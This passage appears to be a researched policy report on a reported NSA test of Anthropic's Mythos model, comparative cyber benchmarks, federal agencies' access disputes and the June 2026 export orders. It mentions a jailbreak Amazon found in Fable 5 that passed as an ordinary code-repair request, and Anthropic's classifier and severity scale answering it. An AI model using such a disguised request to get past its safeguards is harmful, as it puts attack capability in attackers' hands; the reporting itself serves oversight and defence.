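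The test also does not show that a foreign government could now read American secrets. To do so, it would need a model as capable as Mythos, a way into the isolated networks, and working exploits for the flaws it found there. The official described only the discovery of the flaws.

### Which model did the NSA test?

The test probably used Mythos Preview, the model from April, although no official has publicly said so. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, and the hearing at which Warner spoke was due to begin at 10 a.m. on June 11. If the test used Mythos 5 after its release, the NSA had about two days to set up the model, run the exercise and brief Rudd, who also had to tell Warner in that time. Axios reported in April that the agency was already using Mythos Preview, so it had plenty of time to test that model.

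News outlets disagree about which model was involved. VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test* names Mythos 5, while TechRadar names Mythos Preview. Many others wrote only "Mythos" or referred to Anthropic's "latest" model. Neither Warner nor the official quoted by the Associated Press gave a version, so an outlet that named one was probably guessing. Mythos 5 was the natural guess in late June because it was in the news.

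Early access could undermine the argument from timing. The US government tested Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, before Fable 5 was released. If the NSA also received Mythos 5 early, it could have used it for the exercise in May or early June. No one has reported that it did, so the exercise more likely used Mythos Preview.

The difference affects what the test can show about the June 12 order, which did not restrict Mythos Preview. It matters less for judging the danger because, according to Anthropic, the two models were similarly capable.

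### What nobody has published

On June 21, the security blog The CyberSec Guru looked for official documentation and found no incident report, technical bulletin or disclosure of the flaws. The officials who spoke later that week did not provide any.

The most important missing detail is how many systems were tested. "Almost all of our classified systems" could mean nearly every classified system the government runs, which no red team could plausibly test in hours, or nearly every system in one exercise. IBTimes UK took it the second way, writing that Mythos had got into nearly every classified system "it was tested against", but Warner did not say those words. If the NSA tried ten systems and Mythos found a flaw in nine, "almost all" would be true of the exercise, but the result would be weak evidence about the thousands of other computers that hold secrets.

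The severity of the flaws is also unknown. A flaw that lets an intruder crash a printer server and one that opens an entire archive of intelligence reports would both count as vulnerabilities. Nor has anyone said how much human help the model had. A specialist might have chosen the targets, supplied passwords and discarded false alarms, which would make Mythos a powerful tool for experts. If the specialist only typed one instruction, Mythos could let almost anyone with access to it do an expert's work.

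The government has not said whether it fixed the flaws. The NSA could correct a badly configured server itself, but the manufacturer might have to fix a flaw in a commercial product, and someone would then have to carry the update into a network with no internet connection.

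## How much did the loss weaken the NSA's search for software flaws?

The loss probably weakened the search only slightly, and for a short time. Defense One wrote only that the change "could disrupt at least some" of the agency's work with Mythos. Nobody has published a measurement from inside the NSA, so any estimate has to start from public tests that compare Mythos with other models. Those tests suggest that staff who build exploits lost more than staff who look for flaws.

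### Mythos and its rivals in June 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most useful independent tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model starts with a foothold inside the network and must take over all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

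In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on the market, took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are so few that luck could explain much of the gap on either network. On June 11, the day before the order, the research group Epoch AI published a broader comparison, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The margins of error overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), but Mythos Preview was also well ahead on new and harder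 benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI, some people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners received a stronger version.

Far fewer scores exist for Mythos 5, the model that parts of the NSA are known to have lost access to. One is from CyScenarioBench, a test by the security firm Irregular that counts only attacks completed from start to finish.

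| Test | Mythos models | Other models available in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, full takeovers | Preview: 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, full takeovers | Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 0 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, completed attacks | Mythos 5: 36.7%; Preview: 29.2% | Claude Opus 4.8: 16.6% |
| Epoch AI's index, months ahead of trend | Preview: about 7 | GPT-5.5: about 3 |

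An NSA team that lost Mythos 5 but kept Mythos Preview therefore lost a modest amount of capability. It may have noticed the higher price more, since Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was two and a half times that of Mythos 5. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt, so a team on a fixed budget gets less from a more expensive model. A team that lost both versions and fell back on Opus 4.8 would have been using a model that scored less than half as high as Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench.

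AISI's two networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The scores may therefore exaggerate how much Mythos would help an NSA team trying to enter a defended foreign network. They are less misleading about work on the agency's own machines, where nobody is trying to remove the testers.

OpenAI's models have since surpassed these results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on CyScenarioBench. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 27%, slightly below Mythos Preview. In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's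 typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on the network, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so there is no direct comparison with Mythos 5.

### How much better was Mythos at finding flaws?

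Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark still hard enough to separate the best models at finding flaws in source code. The evidence on finding flaws comes mainly from organisations that used Mythos Preview and counted the flaws it found.

Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

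Anthropic did not explain how the partners graded severity. In the company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. If the partners also relied on the model's ratings, the number of serious flaws they found may be nearer 6,000 than 10,000.

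The counts also don't show that older models would have missed these flaws. Glasswing partners had free usage, so they were searching much harder than before. Epoch AI thought this extra searching might explain much of the rise. It pointed to curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools had.

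This is one unusually well-checked program, and the NSA presumably also examines less thoroughly checked software. Still, Epoch AI seems right that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Both save specialists time, which fits the report that the NSA was impressed by the model's speed and efficiency. If so, a team without Mythos could still find many of the same flaws but would spend longer sorting real ones from false ones.

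### Reasons to think the loss was serious

Anthropic wrote on June 30 that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". The company was promoting its own product, but the benchmarks support its claim about exploiting vulnerabilities, while its claim about finding them is harder to check.

The NSA's own reaction is stronger evidence, because its specialists had compared the model with their other tools, as Curry reported. If it still impressed and alarmed them, as The New York Times wrote, it was probably useful to them. But they were reacting mostly or entirely to Mythos Preview, and some of them may have kept access to that model.

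The loss also came at a bad time. On June 22 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They urged organisations to use AI for defence because adversaries were already using it to move faster. David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity director, signed the statement while parts of his agency had no access to Mythos 5.

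Losing access for a few weeks matters if attackers could get comparable tools without safeguards within months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a two-week interruption would use up roughly a tenth of it.

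The Five Eyes warning is weaker evidence about Mythos in particular. The agencies named no model, and most of their advice was the familiar kind, to install updates faster, replace old systems and limit who can reach important ones. They gave defenders a good reason to use AI, but not a good reason to depend on one company's newest model.

### "Not uniquely good"

The security experts who called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" sent their open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross on June 14, asking them to lift the order. More than 100 people signed it, including some from Adobe, Zoom, Google and Nvidia. Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits and training, KIRO 7 reported.

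The same letter said the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a model can be the best without being far ahead. In that case, the order could hurt defenders without doing much to stop attackers. Suppose Mythos 5 would find 100 flaws in a company's software and a rival model would find 90 of them. A foreign spy without access to Mythos 5 could use the rival and still have 90 ways to attack. The company could also switch to the rival, but it would miss the other ten flaws and lose time changing its tools.

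This argument depends on rivals being close behind. They probably were at finding flaws, and Anthropic's tests of the flaws in Amazon's report gave the same result, though those flaws were easy ones. Epoch AI's evidence suggests a real gap in building exploits, so the order may have denied something useful to foreign attackers, but if so, it also denied it to the NSA. Officials could not easily argue both that Mythos 5 was dangerous enough to withhold from the whole world and that the agency would lose little without it.

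### Could the NSA use something else?

The NSA could not necessarily replace Mythos 5 with GPT-5.5 the same day, as a private company could, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency and the agency's classified networks reportedly lacked enough of the newest chips. Anthropic still offered Claude Opus 4.8, but the NSA would have needed the Pentagon's permission to use it. The model's ordinary safeguards might also have blocked some requests, although Anthropic had a programme that lifted certain safeguards for approved security professionals.

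An agency can run open-weight models on its own computers, so no supplier can switch them off. The two that AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese, which would make them an awkward choice for an American spy agency. They were also weaker. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

The agency still had the tools it had used before Mythos, and other organisations were finding new flaws without depending on a single model. In May Microsoft announced a system that combines several AI models. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), the system had helped researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins. No one has reported that the NSA used it, but its results show that a search of Microsoft's software could continue if one model became unavailable.

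### What an interruption costs

Private customers described the disruption more openly than anyone at the NSA. Camille Stewart Gloster, a consultant and former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that the shutdown would cut short an early period of experimentation. Companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test new defences. She also warned that a ban on foreign nationals could split security teams, slow repairs and push staff towards less visible workarounds. That concern applies much less to the NSA, whose employees are all US citizens.

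Stopping a trial halfway can waste work already done. If a team comparing Mythos 5 with an older tool on the same program loses access to the model, it cannot repeat a doubtful result or ask for an exploit to confirm a suspected flaw, and starting again with another model spoils the comparison. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reports that AISI lost access to models it was evaluating. The article's headline repeats a claim that a US official had disputed, so its account of AISI may also be unreliable. No one has reported that the NSA had to abandon a test.

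Switching models also takes work when a team has built its tools around one. Glasswing partners wrote reusable instructions for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic offered software that used the model to map a program, search its parts and sort the results. Another model may follow the same instructions badly or raise more false alarms, so engineers have to test everything again. Microsoft designed its system to avoid this problem. Taesoo Kim said in an interview with Microsoft that the system was "not bound to a particular model like Mythos".

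The NSA may have been more exposed to this problem than most customers because, as Small Wars Journal noted, Anthropic engineers were reportedly on site adapting Mythos to its needs. Anything they had adapted to Mythos 5 would have stopped working, but the model had been out for only three days. Work on Mythos Preview could have continued wherever the agency kept that model. It is not known whether the engineers stayed during the shutdown or whether Anthropic reduced its support.

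A short pause in finding flaws may have mattered little for defensive work, because repairs were already far behind. By May 22 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. An NSA team with a similar backlog could have spent the pause fixing flaws it had already found. A team building exploits for use abroad had no such backlog, and it also lost Mythos's help with exploit building, the skill in which the model was furthest ahead.

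## Why did other federal agencies lack access and guidance?

All but a few federal agencies still lacked access to a Mythos model in mid-June 2026. White House officials had told them in April that access might be coming, but had not issued general rules for using the model. The most likely explanation is that the White House kept the decision for itself and never made one for the civilian government as a whole.

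### The April promises

On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, federal chief information officer Gregory Barbaccia emailed technology and cybersecurity chiefs at the Cabinet departments with the subject line "Mythos Model Access". Barbaccia, who oversaw technology across the government from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), wrote that OMB was setting up safeguards so that agencies could begin using the model, and that they should expect more information "in the coming weeks", according to *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Bloomberg story that revealed the email.

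Barbaccia promised less than that headline suggests, since he gave no date and did not commit OMB to giving anyone access. He wrote that the safeguards had to be in place before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". The published extracts don't explain how the model would be modified, but they imply that the White House meant to control the release rather than let each department make its own arrangement with Anthropic.

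On April 17 an OMB spokesperson played down the email, saying that there were no policy changes and no OMB policy process on the issue, and that "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies" (Nextgov/FCW, *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, 2026). This does not strictly contradict Barbaccia, since officials can prepare safeguards without changing a policy. But a department that read both statements would not have known whether to plan for Mythos.

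Other parts of the White House were still negotiating with Anthropic. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had described talks about using the model within the government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Amodei attended a meeting at the White House on the day of the OMB denial, and that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive".

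Barbaccia sounded cautious by April 28. In CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026), he said that no federal agency had deployed Mythos and that he knew the model only from evaluations and benchmarks. This seems to conflict with the report nine days earlier that the NSA was using it. He may have meant civilian agencies or not counted trials as deployment.

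He also doubted that laboratory results would carry over to a network with alarms and human defenders. He pointed out that some flaws are exploitable only for a few nanoseconds while a computer starts up, so an agency has to know which systems matter most before deciding what to fix. These doubts would justify a slow start, but he did not give them as the reason for the delay.

Around the same time, White House officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation and adopt its new models, including Mythos. Axios reported that they had invited companies to "table reads" of draft wording, some of which could have softened an OMB directive against using Anthropic in the government. One source called the effort a way to "save face and bring em back in". The White House replied that any announcement would come from the president and that the rest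 was speculation.

In March, a federal judge blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic's products, and Axios noted that agencies could still use the company's models while the lawsuits continued. But the order was only preliminary, and Trump had publicly told every agency to stop using the products. An official at a civilian agency who signed up for Mythos in April would have been relying on a court to protect a decision the White House might resent. Written guidance would have removed most of that risk.

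Neither the email nor the draft seems to have led to general guidance by mid-June. Technology chiefs were still complaining on June 10 that they had none, and the two documents on AI that Trump signed that month do not mention Anthropic or the designation. In July, Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026) reported that Barbaccia, who had promised more information, would leave in August.

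### Who had the model and who did not

In April, the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had access to Mythos Preview, but two sources told Axios that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian agencies' networks and helps companies such as banks and power plants protect theirs, so it was an obvious candidate for a model that Anthropic was distributing for defensive use.

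Before the limited release, Anthropic briefed CISA staff and other officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities, a company official told Bloomberg. It is unclear why CISA then went without access. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The administration wanted to cut CISA's budget by as much as $707 million. That same year, it was asking for $7.7 billion more for civilian agencies' technology overall, according to Federal News Network. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA had slowed its efforts to get Mythos.

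The administration had also moved influence over cybersecurity policy from CISA to ONCD, the White House cyber office. ONCD's head, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials negotiating wider civilian access. CISA would have been a main user of the model, but it was not leading the talks.

The Treasury was also negotiating for access, because it wanted to look for flaws in its own software. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had joined the head of the Federal Reserve in urging Wall Street leaders to use the model on their systems, but his own department was still trying to get it. The Pentagon still used Claude in highly sensitive systems, but under older terms and without the latest updates, according to Axios.

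CISA's access changed in June. On June 3, Andersen promised federal partners "some specific artificial intelligence platform access" before the end of the week but did not name a model, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Two weeks later, a US official and a second person told Defense One that CISA had full access to Mythos Preview, which the official said had arrived about a week earlier, or around June 10 (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). Nobody described it as the modified version Barbaccia had mentioned.

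### The complaints about the White House cyber office

By then, several senior technology officials were unhappy with ONCD and were telling reporters so on condition of anonymity. Five people described the dispute to Nextgov/FCW, whose June 10 article also ran in Defense One as *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. Some agency chief information officers (CIOs) wanted directions for scanning their networks with Mythos, while others wanted to know why they didn't have it.

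The first of the five described "tremendous frustration". This person said ONCD had largely prevented technology officials from making their own decisions about AI models while it put much of its energy into talks with industry. The person also said that CIOs watched private companies use the models while being "arbitrarily blocked" themselves, and that there was a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic. A second person complained of "zero communication" from ONCD about Mythos.

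The prohibition is the most serious charge but has the least support, since only one person alleged it and the article cites no written order. It cannot have covered all contact throughout the spring, because Anthropic briefed agency CIOs on May 7 and 8. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that those sessions dealt mainly with how to defend against attacks that use advanced AI. Perhaps CIOs were allowed to hear about the danger from Anthropic but not to arrange a trial of the model, or perhaps the prohibition came after the briefings.

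The charge of silence is easier to believe because two of the five made it, and the official who told reporters about CISA's access made a similar complaint a week later. ONCD did not respond to a request for comment on the June 10 article. Several of its top officials, including its head of policy, had recently made plans to leave, which probably made matters worse.

A fourth person in the article did not blame ONCD, and said that the office had sometimes lobbied for wider access to the most advanced models, though its approach "may not be uniform". That agrees with the April report that Cairncross was negotiating on behalf of civilian agencies. ONCD may well have been arguing for access inside the administration while telling the agencies almost nothing, in which case a CIO waiting for an answer could not have known whether the office was seeking access or blocking it.

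The same person cautioned that CIOs did not all share these concerns. Some offices were keener on Mythos than others, depending partly on how mature their cybersecurity already was. The model was also no "magical silver bullet", because an agency would still have to confirm each reported flaw and decide how to respond. Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, for example, produced false alarms and inflated severity ratings. An agency with few security staff could soon have more reports than it could handle. This is a good reason to start with the agencies that can check the results, but it hardly explains leaving the others without instructions.

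Some CIOs had stopped waiting and were working with companies to install fixes faster, hear about new flaws sooner and automate more of the repairs, according to a third person who had talked to at least three of them. These steps would help an agency defend against an attacker with a model like Mythos, whether or not the agency ever got access to one.

### The June 2 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Smalley reports in *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week* that the earlier version would have asked developers to show the government their models 90 days before release. The final order asks for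 up to 30 days, and developers can decline.

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets this review up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than the review before public release that news reports described. The government would therefore see a future Mythos before the companies in Project Glasswing did. The review did not help agencies that wanted Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April. The text also doesn't make clear whether ordinary departments could use a model during the 30 days or whether only testers would see it.

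A less prominent clause mattered more to civilian agencies. In it, Trump gave CISA 30 days, until July 2, to issue directives and guidance to "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools for agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. These tools were to include "covered frontier models" where appropriate.

The government had not yet defined that category. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models belong in it, after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to develop the test and set the threshold. CISA therefore had to arrange access to covered frontier models a month before the deadline for deciding which models were covered. Mythos Preview would very probably qualify, but a CIO who read the order on June 2 had no official decision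 confirming that.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry that would coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and help distribute fixes. This at least addressed the problem of unchecked reports.

Trump added in the June 2 order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised requiring a licence to release or distribute a new model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two frontier models. The department relied on export control law, so it did not violate the order, but agencies that had taken the order as a sign of a hands-off policy had reason to be surprised.

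### The June 5 memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for what it calls the national security enterprise, meaning the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems or have a national security role. It covers the NSA, but applies to a mainly civilian department only for its national security work.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets a policy of making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It gives the defence secretary and intelligence chiefs 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can quickly adopt such models from several suppliers. Read alone, these passages support the case of anyone at the NSA who wanted Mythos.

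Other passages could count against Anthropic. Agencies must make sure, through their contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system their staff depend on, or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out this clause to its clients a week later in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

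The memorandum names no company, but the Pentagon could easily have cited the clause against Anthropic, since its main complaint was that a supplier with objections might restrict or alter a model the military relied on. Anthropic could have replied that openly refusing two uses in a contract is different from secretly disabling a product. Agency heads could grant waivers of up to a year where national security required it, for purposes including testing. They had to report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

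| | June 2 executive order | June 5 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who could gain access | Civilian agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure | The military, intelligence agencies and others with national security work |
| How | CISA guidance on covered frontier models, "where appropriate" | Faster purchasing from several suppliers |
| Deadline | July 2 | October 3 |
| Position on Anthropic | Does not mention it | Does not mention it, but allows waivers for suppliers that breach the policy |

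A week after the memorandum, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in a way that the memorandum's contract rules did not cover. Trump had told agencies to guard against a company or an adversary cutting off their access. Anthropic did switch the model off, but only because the government had ordered it to exclude foreigners.

### What changed after June 12

Until June 12, civilian agencies were mainly waiting for permission. The June 12 order led Anthropic to turn off Mythos 5 for everyone, so agencies could no longer use the newest model even with permission. They also lost Fable 5, the closest model on the market to the "modified version" in Barbaccia's email, though its safeguards against hacking would have made it a poor substitute.

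At least one civilian agency could still use Mythos Preview. On June 17, five days after the order, Defense One reported that CISA had full access to it, and distinguished the preview from the two models that the government had restricted. If CISA had access then, Anthropic was evidently not withdrawing the preview from the government in general, so if the NSA's red teams lost it, there was probably a more specific cause.

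CISA had access to the model, but the official who confirmed this said that ONCD had still not set clear parameters for how the agency should use it.

The guidance agencies did receive was about fixing flaws. On June 10 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a compulsory instruction to federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and put off lower-risk ones. CISA linked it to AI, which was increasing the number of known flaws and leaving less time to fix them before attackers struck, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The directive was useful to agencies with too many flaws to fix at once, but it did not explain how to get Mythos or scan with it, which CIOs had asked.

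White House officials had meanwhile been considering a way for most agencies to do without the model. Kelley reported on June 11, in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, that three people, including a White House official, had described a plan for CISA to coordinate Mythos scans across the government. CISA would search other agencies' networks for flaws, including those visible from the internet. Dozens of departments would not have to negotiate separately with Anthropic, and the model would be run by people experienced in assessing reports of flaws. But each department would depend on an agency that had just lost a large part of its staff.

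Similarly, by early July CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was using Mythos to look for bugs in government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. The team tests security and stages attacks across the government, and two of the story's three unnamed sources said it had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how serious they were or how much code the team had covered, and it did not say which version of Mythos the team used. The story appeared four days after CISA's deadline for guidance on access, but it mentions no rules for departments that wanted to use the model.

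## Did the NSA get the model back, and on what terms?

By August 2026 the NSA could use some form of Mythos, but it is not publicly known whether or when the teams that lost Mythos 5 got it back. Officials told The New York Times that month only that the agency was allowed to use "versions" of the model on an "experimental" basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had removed the legal obstacle in two steps, on June 26 and June 30. A classified contract for longer-term access was nearly finished in May, but nobody has reported that it was signed.

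### The June 26 letter

Two weeks after the June 12 order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he would let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner obtained the letter and reported that more than 100 US institutions would get the model. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. All his other restrictions stayed in force, including those on Fable 5.

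He had addressed the June 12 letter to Dario Amodei, but sent this one to Anthropic's chief compute officer. Amodei had stayed out of the negotiations with Commerce, which reduced friction, according to sources cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials instead. The officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, though it was unclear at the time what that required.

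The government released Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and Fable 5 did not. Fable 5 needed a repair because Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. The safety of Mythos 5 depended on who was allowed to use it, so officials could manage the risk by approving a list of users.

### Was the NSA on the list?

No published account names the NSA among the June 26 partners. Anthropic described them as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* refers to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Washington Examiner and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) both said the partners included government agencies, but neither identified the agencies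 or gave a source for this.

The NSA was probably on the list of approved institutions, but this is a guess from the circumstances. It helps protect the government's classified systems and employs only US citizens, and Defense One had reported its loss of access earlier that week. Officials who approved a hundred other institutions would have needed a reason to leave it out. Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation could have been that reason, since the Pentagon was still trying to remove the company's products.

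### The controls end, with conditions

Lutnick lifted the export controls on both models on June 30. Reuters saw his letter, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Access to both models returned on July 1.

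After that date Anthropic needed no export licence to serve the NSA, a bank or a firm in Seoul. Yet it said in its June 30 announcement that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of Project Glasswing, at home and abroad. The government evidently kept some influence over who received the model even without a licence requirement. Anthropic may have accepted this as part of its promised cooperation, or it may have wanted to avoid another dispute over a partner like SK Telecom. On July 1 it wrote that access to Mythos 5 was "now restored" but did not specify whether that meant every partner.

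Lutnick also kept the power to reimpose restrictions. In the June 26 letter, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed. In the June 30 letter, he added that he could also do so if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Such letters take effect immediately, so another shutdown could come as quickly as the first.

Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. No account of either letter mentions an exemption for federal agencies, so a new order with the same wording could cut off the NSA in the same way, unless Anthropic had by then found a way to keep verified Americans connected.

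### What Anthropic changed in Fable 5

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and expects answers in the remaining cases to lack the detail an attacker would need.

The change also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how often these occur, so the tradeoff is hard to judge. Some increase was likely because the technique resembled an ordinary request to repair code. The 99% figure covers only that technique, and a request disguised differently might get through more often.

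The classifier did nothing to Mythos 5. An NSA analyst who regained that model would presumably have found it unchanged.

Anthropic also set out to measure how bad a jailbreak is, since the lack of any agreed measure had helped to turn a technical report into a political crisis. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools, including weaker models, already offer.
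- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low for capability gain, because every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. Its breadth is harder to score, because nobody has published tests of the technique on harder targets. Honest judges could therefore still disagree about breadth, but that is a more specific question than the one argued over on June 12, which was whether the problem was "real". Anthropic named no government agency among those drafting the scale, and Lutnick's reported letters do not tie any future order to it.

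The company also promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic committed to more than the three conditions in Lutnick's letter. For any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it would give selected agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work beside the testers. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and join the software-flaw clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered on June 2. It would also set up joint research teams with a "significant compute allocation" and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

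Anthropic gave no amounts or dates for these promises. It did not say which agencies would receive early access, though it listed "relevant national security agencies" among those it had worked with that spring. It also acknowledged that the list of promises combined new proposals with work already under way, and it had been testing models with the government for almost two years. It is therefore unclear how much the administration gained from the June 12 order.

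Faster reporting probably matters more than earlier testing. The government tested Fable 5 before its release, but that did not prevent the crisis. Amazon then reported its finding to Anthropic, and the White House heard about it from Amazon's chief executive instead of Anthropic. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic would have had to report a significant finding to officials itself, but it considered this one minor, so its promise might not have covered it.

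### The classified contract

The most detailed account of the NSA's terms predates the shutdown. In late May, US officials told The New York Times that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract to keep the agency supplied (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). The contract would bar the use of the model on Americans' data and would omit the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had demanded in its own negotiations with Anthropic.

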